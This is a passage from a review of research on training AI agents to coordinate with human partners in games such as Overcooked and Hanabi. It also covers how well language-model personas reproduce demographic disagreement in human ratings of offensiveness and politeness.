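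The new agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while agents from the three older methods scored between 16 and 23. The script is an extreme case, so Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, in five groups with one kitchen each. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as high as possible. They clearly preferred the new agent. In the tomato kitchen, only the new agent ever correctly added a tomato to a pot already partly filled with tomatoes. When people chose onions, it did about as well as the others. In a kitchen with three pots and three kinds of soup, it averaged 383 points with people, while the others averaged 317 to 324.

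Yu and colleagues also prove that there is some distribution of hidden rewards for which the best agent would do almost as well with people as any agent could. The proof relies on the fact that any fixed way of playing is optimal for some reward. If a player gets a small bonus for randomness, the optimal choice is to take each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value and α is the size of the bonus. One can therefore use the logarithms of a person's action probabilities to work out the values, then find a reward that gives those values.

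The rest of the proof approximates all possible ways of playing with a finite list and finds a reward for each. It then gives each reward the same probability that the matching behaviour has among people, but nobody knows that distribution. The theorem shows that hidden rewards are flexible enough to describe people, but it gives no reason to think that 36 random draws will include the right ones.

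The list of possible behaviours is also too long to search. If probabilities come in steps of one tenth, there are 3,003 ways to spread them over the six actions in Overcooked. A game with only ten situations would then have about 6 × 10^34 ways of playing, and Overcooked has far more than ten. Yu and colleagues make the search manageable by considering only rewards for a short list of kitchen events. Somebody has to write that list, and although it is a sensible guess about what people care about, the theorem doesn't cover this restriction.

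The theorem also does not cover people who adapt, because it assumes that a person's next action depends only on the current state of the game. Most people would probably stop passing onions to a partner who had ignored the last two, but the theorem excludes that behavior.

### Partners from language models and from human limits

Teiletche and colleagues describe the game to a language model and prompt it for many different styles of play, such as a cook who only moves onions to the pot. The model then selects the descriptions that seem most realistic, relevant and specific, and writes each one as a short program that can play the game. A second model, which can interpret images, checks whether the program's play matches its description, and a third suggests corrections. The programs then serve as the partner population.

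Agents trained with these partners had the highest average score in all four games, although in two of them the lead over CoMeDi was within the variation between runs. Variety again mattered up to a point. Teiletche and colleagues always used eight partners in Overcooked but varied how many were distinct, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct partners, the trained agent scored about zero with at least one of the scripted test partners. With three or more, its worst score rose sharply. Measured diversity levelled off at about four distinct partners.

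However, the results varied a great deal. The worst score in Overcooked averaged 31 over five runs with a standard deviation of 45, so some runs produced an agent that was nearly useless with one of its partners. The programs matched their descriptions in only about two thirds of trials. The method measures diversity by the distance between descriptions as text, which doesn't guarantee that two partners call for different responses. Above all, the test partners were scripts. The language model was asked whether a real player might plausibly play this way, but its answers haven't yet been checked with real players.

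In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) object to choosing partners' goals at all, because the choice reflects the designer's ideas about how people differ. They give their partners human limits instead, which are easier to measure. The partners pursue the official score, but they respond to events after a delay of about 140 to 190 milliseconds, pause after each action, and cannot detect changes in speed or tilt too small for a person to notice. Each partner gets its own values for these limits, within the ranges that psychologists have measured.

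The game is Lunar Lander, in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. To test whether the limits make partners more humanlike, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people they knew from work fly the craft alone, then compared them with the artificial players on 22 features, such as how long they pressed each key. The constrained players were at a distance of 4.1 from the people and the unconstrained players at 7.4, while two random halves of the human group were 1.2 apart. The limits therefore made the artificial players more humanlike, but the players were still easy to tell apart from people.

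The constrained players also varied less than people do. The average time that a player held down the main engine key had a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds among people and 49 among the constrained players. People also tended to favour one side when steering, which the constrained players hardly did, and people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, compared with 131 for the constrained players. Slow nerves and muscles evidently explain only part of human clumsiness. Inexperience, hesitation and personal habit, which the model leaves out, may well explain much of the rest.

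Training with more realistic partners hasn't yet produced a better teammate. The agent trained with constrained partners scored about the same as one from Fictitious Co-Play when each played with 30 partners from methods that neither had trained with. If it has an advantage, it should appear with people. Simmons and colleagues have scheduled a study in which 100 people will play with agents from four training methods, but their paper reports no results from it.

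### Do artificial test partners predict scores with people?

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, researchers mostly rely on cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. The runs usually share the same code and differ only in their random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes the test too easy. They varied the programming details of one training method, kept the 11 versions that learned to play competently, and paired agents across versions. These pairs scored 4.85 on average, compared with 4.89 for pairs from different runs of the same version. For this method and game, varying the seed was a good substitute for varying the code. But both agents in every pair had learned by the same method, which is never true of an agent paired with a person.

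When researchers have tested agents with both a human proxy and real people, large differences between agents have tended to appear in both tests. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play beat the agent trained with a human clone, which beat self-play, in both tests. Removing the checkpoints made performance much worse in both. MEP also came out ahead with a human proxy and with people.

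Small differences between methods are much less reliable. When Yu and colleagues tested hidden-utility self-play with human proxies, it beat its rivals in one kitchen and roughly matched MEP in a more complex one. With people, the methods were about equal in the first kitchen, and hidden-utility self-play was significantly better in the second. One likely reason is that the proxies were too uniform. When Yu and colleagues plotted how recorded human players and their clones divided up the cooking and delivering, the clones covered only part of the human range.

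Even a perfect prediction of the score would miss some of what people care about. Participants in the study by Strouse and colleagues delivered about as many soups with the agent trained with a human clone as with the agent from the population that learned together, but they clearly preferred the agent trained with the clone. People can also hide an agent's faults by working around them. A person who wants a high score may stop using tomatoes after the agent ruins a soup or two, whereas a script will keep using them.

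A bad cross-play result is therefore a good reason to reject an agent, but an agent that does well still needs to be tried with people. The study planned by Simmons and colleagues should help show how far cross-play can be trusted by comparing how four methods rank in cross-play and with 100 people. It can't settle the matter alone, because three of the methods averaged between 244 and 252 points in cross-play, so close that their order may be partly luck.

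## What does human data add to artificial partners?

Strouse and colleagues' single human clone was a weak test of what human data can do. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead presents GAMMA, a method that learns from recorded games how to generate new partners. The recordings can come from people, artificial agents or both.

### From recorded games to new partners

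GAMMA is built on a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recorded game into a code of 16 numbers. The decoder uses this code and the game so far to predict the player's next move. It can only predict well if the code captures what sets this player apart, such as speed, skill or a habit of leaving onions on the counter, so nobody has to label these styles.

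For each of the 16 numbers, the encoder gives a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Training then maximises

(log-probability of the moves the player made) − β × (divergence of the code from a standard normal distribution)

where β sets the weight of the second term. For a code with mean m and a spread of 1, the divergence is m²/2 per number. Placing a player at 1 costs 0.5 and placing one at 3 costs 4.5, so the encoder keeps players close to zero unless moving them apart makes their moves much easier to predict. A random draw from the standard normal distribution will then usually land near codes the decoder has practised with. Without the penalty, many draws would land in empty space and produce nonsense.

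For each artificial population, Liang and colleagues recorded 100,000 games between its members. The Fictitious Co-Play population had 24 members. The model can then generate partners that fall between those members or combine their habits. To create a partner, the program draws 16 random numbers, which the decoder uses to play a whole game. The cooperating agent gets a new partner in every training game.

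Human games are much scarcer, and Liang and colleagues had only a few dozen. They therefore trained the model on artificial games first, then encoded the human games and averaged the codes. Estimating an average takes far less data than training a network. They drew new partners around this average instead of around zero, and also used the human games to adjust the decoder. In an early trial, adjusting the encoder as well raised the score with people from 83 to 92 in one kitchen but cut it from 104 to 34 in another, probably because the network memorised the few games it had.

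This is a crude form of density matching, because it moves the centre of the partner population without changing its spread. If half of all people had a code of −2 on some dimension and half had +2, their average would be 0 and the draws wouldn't move.

### Reading coverage from a map

Liang and colleagues also used the encoder to compare populations. They encoded each game, reduced the 16-dimensional codes to two dimensions with t-SNE, and plotted the games as points. The artificial populations left parts of the human region empty, and GAMMA's generated partners filled more of it. A single clone of human play also covered only part of the human region.

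A plot like this can suggest gaps but can't measure them. t-SNE is designed to keep each point near its nearest neighbours, which distorts larger distances. The size of an empty patch therefore means little, and two groups that touch in the plot may be far apart in the full space. The code also reflects any difference that helps predict moves, including superficial ones.

Numbers computed in the full space avoid the distortion but may measure something else. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, measured how well the codes of recorded games matched the distribution from which their generator draws. A good match means that the generator draws codes from regions the decoder was trained on, but not that human play falls in those regions, since all the recorded games were artificial.

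### Nine agents and 80 people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to play one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The games took place in two kitchens. Counter Circuit, a ring around a central counter, was also in the 2021 study. Multi-Strategy Counter is similar but has tomatoes as well as onions, and a cook who adds the wrong ingredient can ruin the soup.

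The table gives the agents' average scores with people. "Direct" agents trained with the original partners. "GAMMA" agents trained with partners generated from recordings of the original partners or, in the human rows, from recordings of people.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-Strategy, direct | Multi-Strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
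| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human play (direct: one clone) | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP and human play | – | 91 | – | 93 |

Generating partners with a model raised the average score in seven of the eight comparisons. In the harder kitchen, the best agent trained directly with an artificial population scored 64, and the one trained with a human clone scored 85. Fitting a generative model to that same artificial population and training with the partners it generated raised the score from 64 to 88, without any human data. Much of the human clone's advantage therefore seems to have come from direct training making poor use of the artificial partners.

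None of the partners in CoMeDi's population used tomatoes, and neither did any partner GAMMA generated from their games. An onion cook paired with a tomato cook can ruin a pot irreversibly, so CoMeDi's safeguard against sabotage discouraged having both kinds in the population. The agents trained with these two sets of partners scored 27 and 35. A generative model can interpolate between the conventions in its recordings and recombine them, but it can't learn a recipe that appears in none of them.

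The agent trained on both artificial and human play had the highest average score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues write that it beat the strongest baselines by 60% and 43%, but their table of scores shows much smaller leads. In Counter Circuit, it beat the strongest baseline, MEP, which scored 76, by 20%. The 60% figure matches its lead over CoMeDi. In the harder kitchen, it beat the strongest baseline, the agent trained with the human clone, by 9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

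Even these figures overstate what human data contributed, because the combined agent also benefited from the generative model. The fairer comparison is with GAMMA trained on MEP games alone. Adding human games raised the score from 81 to 91 (12%) in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 (5%) in the harder kitchen. The first gain is nearly three times its standard error, but the second is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

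Participants also noticed things that the scores did not measure. In the harder kitchen, the agent trained with partners generated from human play scored lower than the one trained with the clone, but participants rated its coordination higher. One participant began leaving onions on the counter to save trips and was pleased to see an agent trained with generated partners do the same.

### Why did the human clone win this time?

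In 2021, the Fictitious Co-Play agent matched or beat the agent trained with a human clone in every kitchen tested, but in 2024 it scored less than half as much as the clone-trained agent in both kitchens tested.

Liang and colleagues suggest that human data matters more in complex tasks. This makes sense for the harder kitchen, where an artificial population has to discover both recipes during training, while a recording of people may simply show them. It also fits the finding that MEP beat the clone in Counter Circuit but lost to it in the harder kitchen. But it can't explain why Fictitious Co-Play also lost in Counter Circuit, where it had been competitive in 2021.

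A smaller partner population may be part of the reason. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play agents, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. But when Strouse and colleagues cut the number to four, deliveries with a human proxy fell by only about a fifth. Other differences between the two implementations probably matter too.

The amount of human data is a poor explanation. Both studies trained their clones on a few dozen games at most, and in the 2024 study the clone did relatively better in the harder kitchen, which had less human data than Counter Circuit. The paper's appendices give inconsistent counts, but both show less data for the harder kitchen. One lists 15 games of about 1,200 steps for Counter Circuit (18,000 steps in total) and 38 games of about 400 steps for the harder kitchen (15,200 in total). The other lists 37 games for Counter Circuit and 11 for the harder kitchen. Data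 quality could still matter, because Liang and colleagues recorded the games for the harder kitchen themselves, while those for Counter Circuit came from an older public dataset.

The choice of participants limits what both studies can show. All 80 people in the 2024 study came from Prolific, 83% of them were under 38, and about half described themselves as new to Overcooked. A few dozen human games will be most useful if the people who recorded them play like the people in the test. If the test used older or more expert players, the average human code might not match how they play. But Strouse and colleagues also recruited online, so recruitment doesn't obviously explain why the two studies disagree.

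A later paper, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), weakens the case that human data is necessary. Its method, GOAT, keeps GAMMA's generator, trained only on MEP games. Instead of drawing partners at random, GOAT uses a second network to search the space of codes for partners that the cooperating agent handles badly.

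GOAT searches for partners with high regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60. When Chaudhary and colleagues searched for low scores instead, the search settled on partners such as one that stood still in a corner. An idle partner scores nothing with anyone, so its regret is zero. The decoder stays frozen during the search, so it can't learn to sabotage the agent.

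Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people in the same two kitchens. In the harder one, GOAT scored 38% more than the version of GAMMA that uses no human data. It also beat the agent trained with a human clone, so an artificial population can be a better training partner than a human clone even in the kitchen where the clone had looked strongest. In the other kitchen, Counter Circuit, GOAT's score was not significantly different from GAMMA's. They didn't compare GOAT with the version of GAMMA that uses human games.

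Both studies probably overstate how certain their results are. For one comparison, Chaudhary and colleagues report a p-value of about 10^−180 from 40 people who each played six games. A p-value that small is hardly possible unless the test treated many observations from the same game as independent. The large differences may well be real, but the smaller ones are less certain.

### A game with thousands of human recordings

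A few dozen games may be too few to show what human data can do. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sets up a test with far more, using the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on a limited number of hints. The team can score up to 25 points, but three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Human players use conventions that give a hint more meaning than its literal content, so a partner who doesn't know them can easily misread hints and bring the score to zero.

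The researchers collected about 148,000 two- and three-player games from the website hanab.live and released 3,079 of them. They used the full collection to build four hidden test partners. Each began as a clone of human play, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get 1,000 games with the test partners through an online service, so they can't train against them.

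| Training method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a human clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone alone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a human clone | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |

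Off-belief learning did best in the two-player game without any human data. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a simple, known strategy had chosen them, which stops private conventions from forming. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse, even with a population of 144 partners. Hanabi allows so many conventions that random training runs are likely to produce few that resemble human ones. A method that works well in a kitchen game may not work in a game that depends on what signals mean.

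More human data reversed the order. The best response to a clone averaged 19.4 points when the clone learned from 1,858 two-player games, and 22.6 when it learned from 101,096. However, the test favours the second agent because its clone learned from the same collection of games as the hidden test partners, so some of its extra points may come from copying the peculiarities of that collection.

The test partners also represent only one online community, whose members follow a documented set of conventions. The partners chose the same move as a human player 63% of the time in two-player games and about 44% in three-player games. Several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, so a different choice isn't always a mistake. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the partners with human players, a step they describe as the ultimate validation.

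Developers can also supply human knowledge in a much smaller form than recorded games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.4 points in the two-player game when given only a description of the game's current state, and 9.9 when also given a written summary of the human conventions. The summary raised the average by more than 80%, although these averages come from only 100 games and newer models may do much better. Where people have written down their conventions, a developer may not need to infer all of them from recordings.

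### Recognising the partner during play

GAMMA's agent has a memory, so it can adjust during a game, but its training doesn't require it to identify the partner. Liang and colleagues tried giving the agent an estimate of its partner's code. The agent learned faster at first but got worse with longer training, so they left the estimate out of the main experiments. Two later methods explicitly identify the partner, and both beat GAMMA in tests with people.

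The first is TALENTS, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. It sorts the codes of artificial players into clusters, each standing for a strategy, and tells the cooperating agent during training which cluster its partner comes from. With a new partner, it has to work out the cluster. Each cluster predicts the partner's next move, and clusters that predict well gain weight. After each update, the program takes a fixed share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all K clusters:

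new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α / K

This keeps every strategy under consideration in case the partner changes. Suppose one of two clusters gives each of the partner's actual moves a probability of 0.8 and the other gives each 0.2. If each cluster's weight is only multiplied by its predicted probability, the first cluster leads by about a million to one after ten moves. If the partner then switches strategy, the second cluster needs 11 moves to take the lead. With α at 0.1, it needs two.

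Li, Shi and colleagues recruited 119 people, who each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or with a best response to the artificial population. TALENTS also received higher ratings for fluency and trust than the best response did.

Some of this gain comes from recognition. When the researchers swapped one artificial partner for another halfway through a game, a version without the sharing step failed to update and scored less in the second half. With artificial partners, the agent averaged 866 points when it had 11 clusters and 651 when it had only one and so had nothing to recognise. But changing the number of clusters also changes the training partners, and the scores don't rise steadily as clusters are added. Four clusters gave 620 and 16 gave 649, both slightly worse than one.

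Yang and colleagues separate the two effects more clearly. Players in their burrito kitchen see only the seven-by-seven patch of squares around them, so partners often disappear from view. Their method, PIP, has two parts. The first improves the partner generator by training its encoder to match another encoder that receives both players' views. The second uses a set of networks to predict where a hidden partner is and what it will do next.

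The test with people had 66 participants, who each played a two-minute game with each of three agents. Teams with PIP averaged 476 points, compared with 356 for GAMMA and 370 for GOAT, and 48 participants ranked PIP first. The researchers then tested the two parts separately, using 12 artificial partners with different preferences:

| Partner generator | Without partner prediction | With partner prediction |
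|---|---|---|
| As in GAMMA | 163 | 183 |
| Improved | 182 | 249 |

Partner prediction and better training partners each add about 20 points alone, which is within the noise because each average has a standard error of 9 to 12 points. Together they add 86 points. This gain has no single split between adaptation and training variety, because partner prediction adds 20 points with the old partners and 67 with the better ones. This is what one would expect if each change depends on the other. Recognising a partner is of little use to an agent that has learned only one way to respond, and an agent that has learned many responses still has to know which one to use.

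Results from another method, E3T, also suggest that recognition and variety depend on each other. E3T predicts its partner's next move, but it trains with a mixture of itself and a random player instead of a varied population. In tests by Li, Shi and colleagues, where players can see the whole kitchen, E3T averaged 549 points with artificial partners, compared with 374 for GAMMA. In the open kitchen used by Yang and colleagues, where players' view is restricted, E3T scored 55 and GAMMA scored 163. Prediction seems to make up for a lack of varied partners only while the agent can keep watching its partner.

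None of the agents in the two human studies were trained on human data. TALENTS and PIP therefore beat the version of GAMMA that uses only artificial partners, and the studies don't show whether they would also beat the version that uses human games, or whether training on such games would improve them further. Human games would probably help TALENTS, since Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that TALENTS can truly generalise only to people who behave somewhat like the players in its training data.

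Recognising what a partner is doing doesn't guarantee a useful response either. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, measured how often an agent controlled by a language model correctly identified its partner's task but still carried on with one that didn't complement it. For example, the agent may identify that its partner has switched to fetching plates but still go to fetch a plate because it is following its old plan. Their method interrupts the plan when the partner's moves contradict the agent's current estimate of what the partner is doing. This greatly reduced the problem in tests with artificial partners. Simpler rules could match the method's score, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game.

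## Do synthetic raters disagree the way people do?

A synthetic rater on contested questions has to resemble the people it stands in for, whereas an artificial partner in a kitchen game does not. A good panel of personas would disagree about the same texts as real people do, by about as much, and with the same groups on each side.

### From a profile to a distribution of opinion

Researchers have a language model simulate a rater from a given group by putting a profile of the rater at the top of the prompt. In Occhipinti and colleagues' setup, the profile might state that the rater is White and 35 to 39 years old. After the profile, the prompt has a question about how offensive the rater finds a Reddit comment, the comment itself, and five options from (A), not offensive at all, to (E), very offensive. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the model should continue with one of the five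 letters.

At this point the model has a probability for every possible next piece of text. Normally a program draws one piece, but researchers can instead take the probabilities of the five letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. Rescaling changes little here, because the five letters already had at least 96.7% of the probability in every model. If (E) gets 20%, the researchers treat this as a prediction that a fifth of the group would find the comment very offensive.

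Reading a model's probabilities as shares of people is convenient but uncertain. A 20% probability for (E) could mean that one person in five would choose it, or that there is a 20% chance everyone would. The alternative is to have many personas give one answer each and count the answers, which is closer to how a developer would run a synthetic panel.

The comments included the one that four men and four women rated differently but with the same average. Its writer hoped that courts would strike down laws about what women can do with their bodies. The table compares the men's and women's ratings with predictions from the open model Llama 70B. It shows ratings (A) to (E) as 1 to 5.

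| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.50 |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 2.50 |
| Model, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 3.47 |
| Model, profile of a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 2.45 |
| Model, profile of a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.20 |

The woman's profile passes a test of matching the women's most common rating, because its most likely answer is also 1. But it assigns only a 3% probability to ratings of 3 or more, which half of the women gave. The man's profile almost perfectly matches the women's average rating, even though it assigns a 1% probability to the rating that a quarter of them chose.

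Both failures show up in similarity scores based on earth mover's distance, where 1 is a perfect match. The man's profile scores 0.91 with the men and 0.80 with the women. The woman's profile scores only 0.67 with the women, so for this comment the model imitated the four women better when it was told it was a man.

### Whose judgments do models reproduce by default?

Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download), with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. They compared the models' ratings with those of 971 people in the United States, who had rated 7,210 texts. The paper reports 43,402 human judgments in total, although its figures for the three tasks add up to 47,740.

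Eleven of the models came in both a base version, which had only the first round of training, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

With no profile in the prompt, the models' predictions came closest overall to the ratings of White people and people with a college degree. The average gap between the models' similarity to White raters and their similarity to Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The models matched men and women equally well. On the offensiveness task, however, the racial gap for instruction-tuned models fell to 0.023, and most of these models came closest to people with a high-school education or less.

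Some of these gaps arise because each text had only about six ratings. That left many groups, especially Black and Asian people, with just one rater per text, which lowers even a perfect model's score. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 1 and the other half 3, and a model predicts exactly that split. If the prediction is compared with one randomly chosen member's rating, half of it is always two steps off, so the similarity is 0.75. With two random members, the similarity averages 0.875. A group with more raters per text will therefore appear easier to imitate.

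To correct for this, the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison 20 times. Among base models, the gaps shrank considerably and a few reversed. The racial gap also shrank among instruction-tuned models, but all of them were still closer to White raters. The data therefore support the conclusion that instruction-tuned models lean toward White raters, but not an estimate of how far.

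### What does a persona change?

Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, though only by 0.014 on average. Their instruction-tuned versions started 0.077 ahead, so a base model with a profile still tended to do worse than its instruction-tuned version without one.

For the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles made almost no difference on average: five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. But the effects differed by group. Profiles brought the models' ratings slightly closer to those of White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They moved the ratings away from those of Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Similarity with Black raters fell by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it fell by 0.087 on offensiveness, which is like moving a third of the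 ratings one step in the wrong direction. There was no similar drop on politeness.

Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, but that description is loose because the second category includes women and people with graduate degrees. The losses are better established than the gains, because profiles made the match worse for all 16 groups when the researchers reworded the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own profile.

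The next table shows how far each group's average rating was from everyone's, and how far the group's profile moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings, both in points on the five-point scale. If profiles worked perfectly, the two figures for each task would be equal.

| Group | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: effect of profile | Politeness: people | Politeness: effect of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
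| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but giving the models a woman's profile raised their offensiveness ratings. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, while the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. The Black profile shifted offensiveness ratings in the right direction, but by about 50% too much. The researchers conclude that profiles call up a stereotype of how a group reacts.

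The fall in similarity with Black raters is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the table is. Suppose a model without a profile rates comments 0.40 points higher than people do on average. Black raters are 0.21 above that average, so the model is 0.19 too high for them. If the Black profile then correctly raised the model's ratings by 0.21, the model would be 0.40 too high for Black raters, and its match with them would get worse. An effect like this probably contributed to the fall, because instruction-tuned models tended to move further from the human ratings when a profile raised their offensiveness ratings.

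The politeness ratings show the reverse. Models without a profile rated the emails about 0.8 points too low, so almost any increase improved the match, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. A better match after adding a profile is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the group.

Larger instruction-tuned models matched people better, but profiles helped large models no more than small ones. The study did not test any leading commercial models, so it does not show whether the strongest current models respond to profiles more accurately.

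### How much disagreement do demographics explain?

Even a model that understood every group perfectly would soon reach a limit, because demographics have little to do with most ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this in ten sets of human ratings. They split the variation into a part due to the text, a part due to recorded characteristics of the rater, and a remainder. Three of the ten show the pattern:

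| What people rated | Due to the text | Due to the rater's recorded characteristics | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 29% | 3% | 68% |
| Politeness of emails | 44% | 1% | 55% |
| Toxicity of social media posts | 24% | 11% | 65% |

The first two rows come from the same collections of ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used. The third has the highest figure for personal characteristics among all ten, and its data also included people's attitudes and media habits. By comparison, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how people voted in the 2012 US presidential election. A persona method that predicts votes well may therefore predict ratings poorly.

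Hu and Collier's regression ignores combinations of characteristics, so it may miss some effects. But a later study with a different method also found small effects. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at disagreement about the same text. In three datasets, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of that disagreement. Two raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

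Group membership can matter for average ratings even if it explains only 3% of the variation. Suppose two equally large groups rate a comment, and ratings overall have a standard deviation of one point. The groups' averages would then be about a third of a point apart, enough to change which of two answers wins a close vote. But if one person from each group rates the comment, the one from the group with the higher average will give the higher rating only about 60% of the time, assuming the ratings follow bell curves.

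The large remainder includes people's moral views, personalities and experiences, but some of it is noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites a finding that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. There is no reason for a synthetic panel to imitate that noise. But most datasets record only one rating per person for each text, which makes it hard to tell a considered minority view from a slip.

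### Most disagreement is within groups

A panel with one fixed answer per demographic profile can reproduce only the differences between groups. Even if every answer were exactly right for its group, such a panel would reproduce about 4% of the variance among people rating the same comment in the offensiveness data. The rest is disagreement among people with the same profile, plus noise. This fits the low agreement within groups that Ali and colleagues found in their toxicity ratings.

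Training a model on demographics and ratings together doesn't solve this problem. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual people's ratings on five tasks, using about 147,000 ratings. One version was given only the text, another was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third was given the text and an identification number for the rater. When raters from the training data rated new texts, demographics improved the predictions a little and the identification number much more. Giving the model both worked no better than the number alone. For new raters, adding demographics gave practically no improvement over the text alone.

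If the model had learned how groups differ, its predictions should have improved for new people too. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore checked which of the raters already seen in training accounted for the gains. Predictions improved for people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, but not consistently for people with common profiles. The model had used unusual profiles to identify individual raters and had learned how those people rate from examples of their past ratings.

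Adding more detail to a persona doesn't reliably help either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the characteristics recorded in five datasets, with five fairly small open models. The best results usually came with one to three characteristics. On toxicity, mentioning LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised one model's agreement with people from 0.28 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On politeness and offensiveness, most models did best with no persona. Adding race to the politeness prompt cut another model's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25.

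Full profiles may look worse partly by chance. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight characteristics but only one way to choose all eight, and the highest of 56 noisy results tends to beat a single result by luck. This doesn't explain why most models did best with no profile on two of the tasks, since the no-profile baseline was also a single result.

Earlier experiments suggest that persona panels also disagree too little. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) took about 136,000 human judgments of possible hate speech and had a model judge the same posts using each rater's profile. They then checked 1,950 combinations of a rater characteristic and the kind of person the post attacked. Human raters with the characteristic differed significantly from those without it in 46% of the combinations, while personas did so in 3.3%. In the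 36 combinations where both people and personas showed a difference, the size and direction of the human differences were unrelated to those of the persona differences.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test with Llama 2, a 2023 model. Six people rating tweets about Brexit had an agreement score of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. Six personas scored between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on the randomness setting. In a second dataset, six of the eight personas resembled none of the real raters. Both studies used models now several generations old, but the newer instruction-tuned models in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues still tended to put most of their probability on one or two of the five options.

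### Why do studies reach different conclusions?

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with individual raters in four datasets and, unlike some other studies, found no consistent bias against any demographic group. The models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on one of the toxicity datasets. All the differences were small, with results between 0.46 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups.

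Brown and colleagues' results mostly agree with those of Occhipinti and colleagues on the offensiveness and politeness data, which both studies use. Both find models closer to White raters on both tasks, closer to people with a college degree on politeness, and closer to people without one on offensiveness. Brown and colleagues reach a different general conclusion by adding two other datasets with different raters. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also reports that the groups closest to a model depend on the dataset and the model. A default lean towards White and college-educated people therefore holds only for certain models on certain tasks, and developers would have to check for it again in their own.

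Brown and colleagues also didn't use personas, so their study doesn't test whether profiles help or harm. They grouped everyone who wasn't White together. In the offensiveness data, Black raters gave clearly higher ratings than average while Asian raters didn't, and a combined group obscures that difference.

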